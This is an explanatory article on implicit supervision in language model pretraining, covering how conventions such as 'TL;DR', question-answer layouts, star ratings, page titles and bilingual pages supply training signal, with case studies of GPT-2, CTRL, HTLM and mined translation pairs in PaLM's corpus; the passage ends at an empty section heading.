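# Implicit supervision in language model pretraining: labels supplied by document conventions

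## What counts as a label in unlabelled text

Implicit supervision is training signal that works like labelled examples, although nobody put it in the corpus for that purpose. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Large ones acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large text corpus. Nobody annotates that corpus, but writers often help their readers by putting an item beside something that serves as its label: a question above its answer, a foreign phrase before its translation, or a long post above "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a one-line summary. Predicting such pages gives the model practice in answering, translating and summarising.

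Some abilities of language models seem to depend heavily on pages that display the answer. A model could in principle learn others from the contexts in which words appear, without ever seeing such a page. It is hard to tell which abilities are which, partly because the model learns both kinds through the same training procedure.

### One loss, two names

Take a document to be a sequence of tokens $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_m$. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, conditional on everything to the left. The training procedure then charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; if it was 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, add up the penalties over the document:

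$$\text{Loss}_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_m) = -\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log \Pr{}_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_0,\dots,x_i)$$

Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make this sum small over the whole corpus, which is the same thing as maximum-likelihood estimation.

Now suppose that one document reads "Q: What is the capital of Peru? A: Lima". Write $q$ for everything up to and including "A:", and $a$ for what follows. The loss splits in two, each part being a sum over its own tokens:

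$$\text{Loss}_\theta(q,a) = -\log \Pr{}_\theta(q) \;-\; \log \Pr{}_\theta(a \mid q)$$

The second part is the loss of supervised training on the labelled pair $(q,a)$, with the same context, target tokens and gradient. When developers fine-tune a pretrained model on requests and responses, they drop the first part. In Xiao and Zhu's example, "Square this number. 2. The result is 4.", fine-tuning counts errors only on "The result is 4.", while pretraining would also count errors on the request.

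This identity was central to the case for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the supervised objective is the unsupervised one evaluated on part of the sequence, so a model at the global minimum of the unsupervised objective would also be at the global minimum of the supervised one. But they called the setting a toy one, and their preliminary experiments found learning "much slower" than with explicit supervision. No real model reaches the global minimum (GPT-2 still underfitted its corpus), and in a web crawl the tokens after "A:" are a tiny fraction of all the tokens that the same weights must predict.

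Current training pipelines deliberately separate the two forms of the loss. *HexaBee-4B* (2026) first trains its translation model on Wikipedia text in several languages, with the loss computed over the whole text. It describes this phase as providing no question–answer or translation pairs, which came afterwards. *Enemray* (2026), on models for the Arabic dialect Hassaniya, uses some poems first as plain documents and later as responses to a request for poetry, with the loss restricted to the response. The poem's tokens are the same both times, and only the text before them changes.

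*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) treats every next token as a "pseudo-label" for the text before it. In "Elon Musk was raised in South Africa", for example, "South" labels the five words to its left. This describes the mathematics correctly, but if every token is a label, the term no longer distinguishes anything. The important distinction is which input a label is attached to. "South" is also the right continuation of "Question: Where did Elon Musk grow up? Answer:", which looks quite different to a human reader. A model trained on a corpus with only the plain sentence has to carry the fact over to the question, whereas a corpus that contains the question and its answer trains the model to answer that question directly.

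### Conventions, patterns and "raw data alone"

A document convention is a human habit of layout or wording that regularly places an item next to its label, answer, translation, summary or source. Examples include putting "A:" after "Q:" and using the phrase "which translates as". The phrase appears in WebText, the corpus that Radford and colleagues built for GPT-2 from the text of slightly over 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. One of the French–English pairs they found there comes from a news item in which the journalist quotes a Canadian politician in French and then gives the English for the newspaper's readers, not as training data. When such a convention improves a model's performance on the matching task, the improvement comes from implicit supervision.

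Developers can also deliberately mix instructions and responses into the pretraining corpus, an option Xiao and Zhu mention but consider expensive and demanding of data. The definition's clause about purpose excludes such data, because it is ordinary supervision given early. Anyone who tests a recent model for implicit supervision therefore has to know what its developers added to the crawl.

The alternative is bottom-up pattern learning, in which a model learns an association from how words and sentences are distributed, without documents that state or display the pairing. It rests on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that much of a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it. Chen (2022), in *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation*, traces this hypothesis to the linguists Harris and Firth in the 1950s. For example, a model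 might learn that "dreadful" and "awful" have similar meanings because both occur near mentions of refunds and apologies, even without star ratings.

All text is made by people, so no corpus is raw in the sense of being free of human intentions. The claim that a model learned something "from raw data alone" therefore needs a narrower meaning. The useful one seems to be that the model would have learned it from the corpus without the documents that display the pairing, which can be tested. Looser statements tend to cover both learning from those documents and learning from the rest of the corpus. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), for example, contrasts the 40 million English–French sentence pairs that a translation system once needed with what pretraining achieves on crawled text, and credits the change to the rich correlations between words within a document. But a French sentence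 followed by its English version is also such a correlation, so the explanation, which may well be true, leaves open whether the model learned French from displayed translations or from everything else.

The distinction between labelled and unlabelled text is one of degree. Examples range from a page with a French paragraph and its English translation underneath, through glossaries, bilingual menus, encyclopedia articles that give their subject's foreign name in brackets, and two newspapers reporting one football result in two languages, to a pair of unrelated novels that share a few names and numerals. The developers of *HexaBee-4B* can fairly say that monolingual Wikipedia text contains no translation pairs if a pair means two sentences, but many Wikipedia articles open with a name in a second script. Experimenters have to choose a cutoff somewhere in this range, and two who choose different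 cutoffs can get different answers without either having made a mistake.

### When the distribution is enough, and when it cannot be

There is a simple argument about when bottom-up learning has a chance. Imagine a language with three words that occur 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and a second language whose three words are their translations and occur equally often. A learner has plenty of text in each language and no page with both. There are six ways to match three words with three words. Score each by how far the frequencies of matched words differ, summed over the three words: the right matching scores 0, and the other five score 20, 40, 60, 60 and 60 percentage points. Rank alone suggests the answer. (It only suggests it, since the speakers of the second language might prefer other topics.)

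Word frequencies suggest a matching less strongly when they are closer together. If they are 36, 34 and 30 per cent, a sample of a thousand words will not reliably put the first two in order, because the gap between them is 2 points and the sampling error on that gap is about 2.6. More text solves this problem. But if all three words are equally common and nothing else distinguishes them, all six matchings fit equally well however much text the learner reads. A cleverer learner could not choose between them either, because exchanging two of the words leaves every statistic unchanged. In that case, one bilingual page showing two of the words with their translations is enough to determine the matching, since the third follows by elimination. A page with a single pair would still leave two possible matchings.

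*AlignFlow* (2019) covers translation between two collections of data without paired examples. It shows formally that if the distribution is symmetric, and the permitted mappings stay permitted after the coordinates are reshuffled, maximum-likelihood training can miss the right mapping even when that mapping is among the candidates. A better optimiser would not fix this, because the problem lies in the data and the objective.

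Ordinary language is much more lopsided than this. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, give the usual intuition for why translation without pairs sometimes works: for a complicated, asymmetric distribution there may be only one simple transformation that carries one language onto something like the other. They then deliberately take up the hard case, in which all the sentences of the source language are equally frequent, and ask whether structure can break the tie. Their illustration has three sentences of Welsh and four of English about which sea animals eat which:

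| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

The learner isn't told which sentences correspond and can't infer it from the order of the rows. But *bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, as "eat" does in every English one, so the two should match. *Siarc* should be "sharks", the only English word that also occurs twice in one sentence. *Eog* is the other word that appears with *siarc*, so it should be "salmon", which leaves *bennog* for "herring". These matches also show that the verb comes first in Welsh.

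For random networks of such facts, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with at least 99 per cent probability the best-fitting translator has an error of at most

$$C\left(\frac{\ln n}{d\,\alpha^{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{r\,\ln n}{\alpha^{2}\,m}}\right)$$

Here $C$ is a fixed constant, $n$ the number of things the target language has words for, $r$ the number in the source language, $d$ the average number of facts per thing, $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) the extent to which the two networks agree, and $m$ the number of source sentences. The second term shrinks as text accumulates. The first does not depend on $m$, so the bound allows errors that would remain even with unlimited text. For example, if one group of animals eat each other in the same pattern as another group, a learner cannot tell the groups apart from the text. Such ambiguities become rare when the language is rich, with $d$ far above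 $1/\alpha^2$. The result is encouraging for bottom-up learning, but its languages are stylised (the accompanying simulations of this model matched 9 source items to 10 target items). They also favour the learner, because random networks with enough links rarely have symmetries.

The words "left" and "right" are nearly symmetric in ordinary text. If they were swapped throughout a library, most sentences would still be plausible, but a sentence saying that most people write with their left hand would not. Displayed pairings probably matter most for abilities that depend on telling such words apart.

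Both routes have worked in practice. *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2018) cites the Rosetta Stone as an early case of working out a dictionary from parallel text. The paper itself is part of later work that matches the word distributions of two languages without parallel text. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) did the same for whole sentences in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*. These results show that the bottom-up route is possible, but not that a particular pretrained model took it when its corpus was also full of bilingual pages.

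### Older names for the idea

Long before GPT-2, researchers were collecting labels that nobody had written as labels. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) started from Freebase, a large database of facts. If Freebase listed Richmond as a place in Virginia, they took the Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both names as likely examples of how English says that one place contains another. Such sentences often don't express the relation. "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France", for example, names a city and its country without saying that one is in the other. But much of this noise averaged out over 1.8 million pairs across 102 relations, and the system extracted 10,000 new facts at a precision of 67.6 per cent.

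Roth (2017), in *Incidental Supervision*, widened the idea to weak signals that exist in the data "independently of the tasks at hand". For example, one can learn how Russian spells "Hussein" by comparing English and Russian news from the same months and looking for names whose mentions rise and fall together. Mentions of "Iraq" would have peaked at the same time, so the method needs a second weak signal, such as similarity of sound. Roth distinguishes this from distant supervision, which produces a complete but noisy training set, whereas incidental supervision never has such a set. Incidental supervision is broader than implicit supervision because it includes both document conventions, such as Wikipedia hyperlinks in which an editor has tied the word "Clinton" to the right Clinton, and bottom-up learning, such as word embeddings learned from neighbouring words alone.

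Chen calls this "natural supervision" and trains models on hyperlinks, section titles, article categories and bilingual text. Chen defines self-supervision as learning from plain text without any annotations, even naturally occurring ones, and complains that plain text often has the useful structure stripped out. Stripping does remove hyperlinks, but much of the structure consists of words, such as "which translates as", and these remain in the text.

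In all three of these programmes, a researcher picks the signal, extracts it and builds a training task around it. In pretraining, the labels are unmarked and mixed in with other text. A page of questions and answers may appear between a recipe and a court ruling, and the same loss applies to every page. Nobody has an inventory of the labels in a web corpus, so finding out what they contributed takes experiments.

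### How to test for implicit supervision

The easiest test is to count the pairs in the corpus and check whether the model does better where they are frequent. A count can establish that the model had pairs to learn from, but a correlation between their frequency and the model's performance doesn't show that the pairs caused the improvement, since a language or topic with many displayed pairs usually has more text of every other kind as well.

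Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, worked through this problem for facts. A model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in" may just name the place that most often occurs near Obama, ignoring the word "born", and corpus counts on their own cannot prove that it does. They considered retraining on altered data the classic remedy but impractical at the scale of large corpora, and estimated the effect from existing models instead. If $Z$ stands for the other factors that influence both the count $X$ and the prediction $Y$, then

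$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

This means comparing cases that are alike in $Z$, then averaging over $Z$. Elazar and colleagues found that co-occurrence did influence the predictions of the 32 models they examined. However, they drew up the causal diagram underlying $Z$ themselves, by discussion, and an influence they left out would bias the estimate.

Researchers can directly test whether the pairs cause an ability by removing them and retraining the model, as they have done with translation pairs. If the ability collapses, that model needed the pairs. The result applies only to one model size and one filter, and a filter misses some pairs and removes other useful text along with those it catches.

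An experimenter can then put one kind back into the cleaned corpus, say glossaries but no translated sentences, and see how much of the ability returns. This can show whether that kind is sufficient, but not whether the original model, trained on all the kinds together, relied on it.

Separating item from label means keeping every question and every answer but putting each answer in a different document from its question. Unlike deletion, this keeps vocabulary and subject matter fixed, but it also breaks up coherent text, which may by itself make the model worse.

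Another option is to change the convention, for instance by replacing "A:" with a nonsense word, either in the training text or only in the prompt. If performance depends on the marker, the convention itself matters. If the model fails when only the prompt's marker changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have learned the answer but not recognize the new marker as a cue for it.

Tracing is the search for the training documents that contributed to a given output. It often uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of a single training example on a single prediction. Tracing can reveal a convention that nobody had thought to look for. However, Elazar and colleagues object that scores for individual examples do not explain a model's behaviour in general, and they cite work from 2022 in which existing methods failed to trace facts reliably.

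## Sentiment in product reviews and summaries after "TL;DR"

In 2017 and 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that models trained only to predict text had learned to tell praise from complaint in reviews and, rather badly, to summarise news articles, skills that usually required labelled data. The two results probably have different explanations. The model seems to have learned sentiment mostly from the bottom up, because the training text almost certainly left out the star ratings. The summarisation result depended on the cue "TL;DR:", which people on the web put before summaries.

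### One unit that tracked sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent neural network on over 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes of text. A recurrent network reads text in order and updates a list of numbers, called its state, at every step. This network had 4,096 of these numbers, or units, and read and predicted text one byte at a time (in English a byte is nearly always a single character). Training made one pass through the reviews and took about a month on four graphics processors.

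To find out what the network's state contained, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. They ran each labelled text through the trained network, took the state after the last byte, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the state's 4,096 numbers. On sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the probe reached 91.8 per cent accuracy, against 90.2 per cent for the best earlier system, an ensemble of 30 models. It matched some older systems with only a dozen labelled examples and beat all of them with a few hundred. A few hundred labels can't teach a classifier much about English, so most of the learning must have happened in pretraining.

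The regression included a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. When the researchers inspected the weights, one unit stood out. On IMDB film reviews, its final values formed two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units together.

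Fixing the unit's value also changed what the network generated. At 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative samples still contained praise. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever suggest that this might be because the corpus had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

They call it an open question why the network represented sentiment so neatly, but they think it likely that sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all reviews are favourable, and that at certain points the next word is either "great" or "awful" and matches the reviewer's mood nine times in ten. A model that ignores mood can at best give each word a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69 each time. A model that has inferred the mood from earlier sentences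 can give the likelier word 0.9, which lowers the average penalty to 0.33. Training therefore favours a running estimate of the reviewer's mood, even without sentiment labels, provided that the mood stays the same for most of the review.

Later work cast doubt on how much the single unit matters. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), found that a classifier without the unit detected sentiment almost as well as before, and sometimes better. A classifier using 100 random units did better than the sentiment unit. This comparison somewhat favours the random units, because a hundred fitted weights can do more than one threshold, but it does suggest that information about sentiment was spread widely through the network. The 92.30 per cent figure shows that the unit is enough for good classification, but other units could carry the same information.

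Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final state was particularly sensitive to the end of the text, so a favourable review with a negative last line might mislead a classifier. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever had earlier found that their method lost some of its advantage when they moved from single sentences to whole documents, and they suspected that the last few sentences had the most influence on the network.

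This weakens the idea that a language model stores sentiment in one place, but it doesn't change the account of how the network learned sentiment, since all its units learned from the same reviews. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of compact representation in a range of later models. Sentiment was mostly captured by a single direction, meaning a weighted sum of activations that can involve many units. Intervening on this direction changed the models' behaviour in toy tasks and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. However, large general-purpose models were probably trained on many web pages that show reviews next to their star ratings, so they are weaker evidence about bottom-up learning than a network trained only on the text of reviews.

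### Did the training text include the stars?

Amazon customers give a star rating with each review, which is a very clean sentiment label. If the training text had included "1.0" above every angry review, the sentiment unit could have come from implicit supervision.

The star ratings were almost certainly missing from the training text, although this is an inference, because Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever don't list the data fields they used. They do write that the network had trained only on "the text of product reviews", with line breaks between reviews. UC San Diego's *Amazon product data*, the page that distributes the collection, describes a format that stores the review text and the rating in separate fields, so anyone who wanted the ratings in the training text would have had to add them. The lack of ratings in the generated samples is also fairly good evidence, because a network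 trained on reviews that all included ratings should have generated some, as a later model did.

The reviews still contained informal labels. Some customers write "five stars from me" in the body of a review, and many finish with a verdict. The network's samples include "Highly recommended" and "Very disappointed". When a verdict follows a description of a broken zip, it labels that description in ordinary prose. Whether this counts as a document convention depends on how broadly the term is defined. Deleting all mentions of stars and retraining would probably change little, since tracking sentiment would still help the model predict the evaluative words throughout a review. Deleting the closing verdicts as well would be a stricter test, and its outcome is hard to predict.

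The researchers also helped the model learn sentiment by choosing reviews as its training corpus. They remarked that it would be unrealistic to expect a good representation of sentiment from a model trained on novels. The subject of the reviews mattered too. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With the full training set of labels it reached 95.22 per cent, slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier that only counted short word sequences. One of the researchers' explanations is that the product reviews used to train the model contain little about hospitality or atmosphere. Bottom-up learning of sentiment seems to need a corpus in which sentiment predicts much of the text, and customer reviews are close to ideal for this.

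### Ratings as control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, used the same Amazon collection but deliberately put the ratings in. CTRL was a model with 1.63 billion parameters from the software company Salesforce. Every training sequence began with a control code that named its source, such as "Wikipedia", "Books", "Reviews", or "Legal" for a Reddit forum on legal advice. In the Amazon data, "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0 could follow the source code. (For pages from the open web, the code included the page's address.) With $c$ for the code and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the tokens of the text, the model learned

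$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}, c)$$

Given the prompt "Reviews Rating: 1.0", the model wrote a complaint about a flimsy phone case. It then began another review with "Rating: 1.0" without further prompting. Samples from the 2017 network do not show this behaviour.

In this layout the rating comes before the review, so CTRL learned to predict text from a rating. A classifier has to go the other way, which Bayes' rule makes possible:

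$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

Keskar and colleagues applied the rule to sources. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." it ranked the legal advice forum first, followed by forums on personal finance and frugality. They assumed that all sources were equally likely beforehand, because the true proportions in the training data gave too much weight to the largest ones. Punctuation could change the rankings. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. They don't report applying the rule to star ratings, so there is no accuracy to compare with the sentiment unit's 92.30 per cent.

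Keskar and colleagues describe their codes as derived from structure that naturally occurs with the text. This is true of the star ratings, which customers supplied. But the researchers wrote the ratings into the training sequences so that the model would respond to them. The supervision was therefore deliberate, even though the researchers did not have to create the labels.

Both models could generate positive or negative reviews on demand. CTRL's users only had to type a rating, whereas experimenters using the earlier network had to find the right unit with labelled reviews and then overwrite its value while the network was running. This suggests that the ratings mainly gave CTRL's users an easy way to control sentiment, which the model could have learned to distinguish from the reviews anyway. The comparison is loose because the two models differed in size, architecture and most of their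 training data. Settling the question would require training the same model twice, with and without the rating lines.

### GPT-2 and the "TL;DR:" test

The difference between having a skill and having a way to invoke it also matters for GPT-2. Radford and colleagues began by observing that a single-task system needs to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, whereas a general system needs to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$. The task description can be part of the text, as in a passage containing the phrase "which translates as".

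Radford and colleagues called such passages "naturally occurring demonstrations". They speculated that a language model with enough capacity would learn to infer and perform the demonstrated tasks, because doing so would improve its predictions. They wanted WebText to include as many kinds of demonstration as possible. They required the Reddit post that linked to a page to have at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), as a sign that somebody had found the page worthwhile. All the demonstrations they list are translations between English and French. They don't report in the main text how often "TL;DR" appears in WebText.

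"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested summarisation on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The researchers added "TL;DR:" after each article, had the model generate 100 tokens, and took the first three sentences as its summary. The model sampled each token from the two most probable options. Compared with always taking the top token, this reduced repetition and encouraged summaries that copied less of the article's wording. A control run left out "TL;DR:". The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

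| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained system at the time | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| Older trained neural system | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
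| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

The cue raised the average by 6.4 points, but GPT-2 still beat three randomly chosen sentences by only 0.4 points, and the random sentences scored higher on word pairs. Its summaries tended to focus on the later parts of the article and confused details such as the number of cars in a crash. Radford and colleagues thought the output resembled summaries but called the performance "rudimentary".

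ROUGE is a poor measure of summary quality here. It rewards copying, so random sentences gain points for using the article's own words, while a good paraphrase loses them. On this dataset it also rewards using the opening of the article, because journalists put the main news first, a document convention that a model trained on news has seen many times. Copying the first three sentences scored within 1.2 points of the best trained system. A system that drew on the end of the article would score badly even if it condensed that part well. The near-tie with random sentences therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 couldn't summarise at all, but it gives no reason to think that it summarised well.

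### What the cue does not reveal

The two GPT-2 runs differed only in the added text, so the extra 6.4 points are the effect of the cue. But the run without the cue is a weak control. Its prompt had no instruction to summarise, so the model continued the news story, and a continuation naturally shares fewer words with a summary.

It is also unclear what in WebText gave the cue its effect. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from pages where "TL;DR" precedes a real summary. It could instead have learned to condense text from abstracts, headlines and paragraphs that begin "In short", and needed only a few examples to treat "TL;DR" as a similar phrase. Or the cue may have done little more than mark the end of the article. A new passage on the same subject will often repeat the main names and events, which is enough to raise a ROUGE score.

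Different prompts could test this last possibility. If a meaningless word followed by a colon had helped as much as "TL;DR:", the gain would have had little to do with summaries. If "In short:" had worked and the meaningless word had not, the model must have learned something about phrases that introduce summaries. Radford and colleagues report only the runs with and without "TL;DR:". Prompts can't show whether the model learned to condense from posts with "TL;DR" or from abstracts, since a model that learned from either might respond in the same way. Testing that would require an ablation, which means removing the "TL;DR" passages and training the model again. If the new model failed on "TL;DR:" but summarised as well as the original after "In short:", the removed passages would have taught the original model only that "TL;DR:" introduces a summary.

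People have written such summaries in large numbers. In 2017, Völske and colleagues built a corpus of them by collecting Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" and separating the summary from the rest of the post. A later collection of the same kind, with posts from 2005 to 2021, has over 9 million pairs, more than twice as many as the first. Its compilers used human annotations to select a higher-quality subset of 1.7 million pairs, which suggests how uneven the quality of free labels can be.

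These collections show that the web contained many demonstrations, but not how many were in WebText. WebText held the pages that Reddit posts linked to, so it presumably lacked most of the posts themselves, where "TL;DR" is very common. GPT-2's training examples of "TL;DR" would have come mainly from blogs, other forums and articles that borrowed the phrase.

### Page titles as summaries

Many web pages carry a short summary in their markup, the code that tells a browser how to display them. Developers usually strip this code before pretraining. In *HTLM*, Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021) kept part of it because a page's title is often an excellent summary of its body. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed scripts, styling and most other code, which on average cut 94 per cent of a page's characters. This left 23 terabytes of text with simple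 markup. They then took BART-Large, an existing model with roughly 400 million parameters, and trained it to restore randomly hidden stretches of each page.

To get a summary, they built a small web page with the article as its body and a gap for its title, then let the model fill the gap. They could also state roughly how many tokens were missing, because they had given the model similar hints in training. For comparison they used PEGASUS, then the best system for summarising without task-specific training. Its developers had pretrained it on news articles from which they had removed important sentences, and it had to generate these. The ROUGE-1 scores on four datasets were:

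| Model and prompt | Gigaword (headlines) | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit TIFU (posts) | XSum (one-sentence summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 23.39 | 32.90 | 14.66 | 19.27 |
| HTLM, markup chosen by the model | 28.73 | 34.65 | 8.15 | 17.14 |
| HTLM, markup chosen by the researchers | 31.61 | 38.51 | 15.81 | 22.34 |

In the middle row, the researchers gave the model an article and its summary as plain text and let it add the markup around them. In the Gigaword example they print, it put the headline in the title and the article in the body of the page. The model had evidently learned to recognize which text looks like a title for the rest. The method worked much worse on Reddit posts, where it scored far below PEGASUS.

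The experiment doesn't establish that page titles taught HTLM to summarise, because HTLM and PEGASUS differ in their training data and objectives as well as in their use of markup. Testing this would require a model trained on the same pages without their titles. Aghajanyan and colleagues also had up to 50 training examples per dataset to help them choose a prompt, and they set the length hint from the average length of real summaries. They credit the improvement to better control over length and style. Even with the examples and the length hint, HTLM scored 38.51 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which is below the 40.38 that Radford and colleagues reported for copying the first three sentences, assuming that both teams computed ROUGE in the same way.

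The PEGASUS result also suggests that a model can learn to summarise without being trained on separate summaries. Its training task hid sentences in ordinary articles, and it scored 32.90 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with GPT-2's 29.34. Its developers designed the task with summarisation in mind, and news articles often open by summarising the story, so this isn't a pure case of bottom-up learning. Still, it's plausible that a model can learn much of the skill from how articles are organised, and that "TL;DR" or a title prompts it to use that skill.

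A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that traces summarisation to particular pretraining documents. The closest match was *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which concerns the influence of training data without tying it to any one task.

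## Translation: sentence pairs that web pages happen to contain

Radford and colleagues removed non-English pages from WebText, GPT-2's training data, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 1.7 million words. They tested GPT-2 on translation anyway. Their prompt listed example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 continued the text by choosing the most likely token at each step, and the researchers took the first sentence it generated as its translation.

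GPT-2 translated poorly. Radford and colleagues reported 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. (BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.) The second score was higher than those of some earlier systems that had learned without translation pairs, but the best of those systems scored 33.5. GPT-2 presumably did better into English because it was trained on far more English than French, and translation requires writing the target language but only understanding the source.

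Some of the French in WebText appeared next to its English translation, like the Canadian politician's remark in the news item, and the rest presumably appeared without one. GPT-2's translation scores alone can't show which kind of French text the model learned from.

Stray text of this kind turned out to be common. In 2022, Blevins and Zettlemoyer found a non-negligible amount of text in other languages in corpora that developers routinely used for English-only models. They argued that this "language contamination" helps to explain why such models can handle those languages. Some of the text was translated, but they didn't mainly aim to measure translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) did, using the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google.

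### Finding the pairs in PaLM's corpus

PaLM's corpus had 780 billion tokens. Half came from social media conversations and about a quarter from web pages, with smaller amounts from books, code, Wikipedia and news. Briakou and colleagues divided it into "instances", each a whole document or a piece of one up to 2,048 tokens long. A language tagger labelled every token. An instance counted as bilingual if it contained at least two unbroken runs of tokens in different languages, each above a minimum length. One language had to be English, and the team looked for 44 others. They found that 1.4 per cent of instances were bilingual.

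The researchers read 100 of the texts identified as English–French. Five were errors, mostly because the other language wasn't French. In 24, the passages in the two languages were unrelated. Another 21 cited names or books in their original language, and ten were conversations that switched between languages. Only 20 contained translations. In the remaining 20, the content in the two languages was related but not translated, as in literary criticism that paraphrased a passage.

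To find the translations automatically, the team split each bilingual instance into sentences and turned each sentence into a vector with an existing encoder, which gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, whatever their language. For each sentence in the less common language, the program found the closest sentence in the other language and kept the pair if the distance was below a threshold. Further filters removed pairs with implausible lengths or the wrong languages. This left more than 30 million translation pairs, and 0.34 per cent of all instances contained at least one. Each of the 44 languages had thousands of pairs, and the most common had more than a million each.

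Most of these pairs were real translations. A conventional French-to-English translation system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, while one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1. The count is a lower bound because the method ignored pairs without English and could not detect translated words or phrases inside a sentence.

Languages with more ordinary text in the corpus also had more translation pairs (a correlation of 0.938), so comparing languages by their number of pairs can't separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the ordinary text.

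### Prompts taken from the corpus

The pairs often followed a label and a colon, such as "French:". Briakou and colleagues collected the most frequent labels and found four kinds: the language's English name, its two-letter code, its own name for itself ("Français:"), and the word for "translation" in the target language ("Traduction:"). They tried each kind as a prompt for the full PaLM model, with no examples. The table gives the scores for translation out of English and, in brackets, the number of times each kind of label appeared among the mined pairs. The scores are in chrF, which compares short sequences of characters and also runs from 0 to 100.

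| Label in the prompt | 4 high-resource languages | 11 medium-resource languages | 29 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French:" (the usual choice) | 52.8 (1,207) | 30.6 (219) | 28.3 (38) |
| "FR:" | 56.7 (506) | 17.2 (62) | 2.7 (0) |
| "Français:" | 60.8 (781) | 46.1 (136) | 42.3 (64) |
| "Traduction:" | 59.1 (831) | 44.6 (352) | 38.1 (122) |

Changing labels such as "French:" to their native forms, such as "Français:", raised the average over all 44 languages by 14 points. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often, 97 per cent of the time with the native label compared with 69 per cent with the English one. On average, none of the alternative labels improved translation into English.

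The two-letter codes are the best evidence that the model had learned a document convention. They helped with French, German, Spanish and Italian, which had hundreds of examples in the corpus. With the low-resource languages, for which the search found no examples, PaLM wrote in the right language only 3.4 per cent of the time.

The success of native labels may have a simpler explanation. "Français:" is a French word, so French is likely to follow it, and a model could learn that without seeing a translated page. In low-resource languages, native labels were less than twice as common as English ones (64 against 38) but scored 14 points higher, which fits this explanation fairly well.

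With five example translations in the prompt, the English and native labels both averaged 50.3. As with "TL;DR:" and summaries, a prompt can fail to bring out a skill that the model has. Briakou and colleagues had to train new models to find out where PaLM's skill came from.

### Removing the pairs

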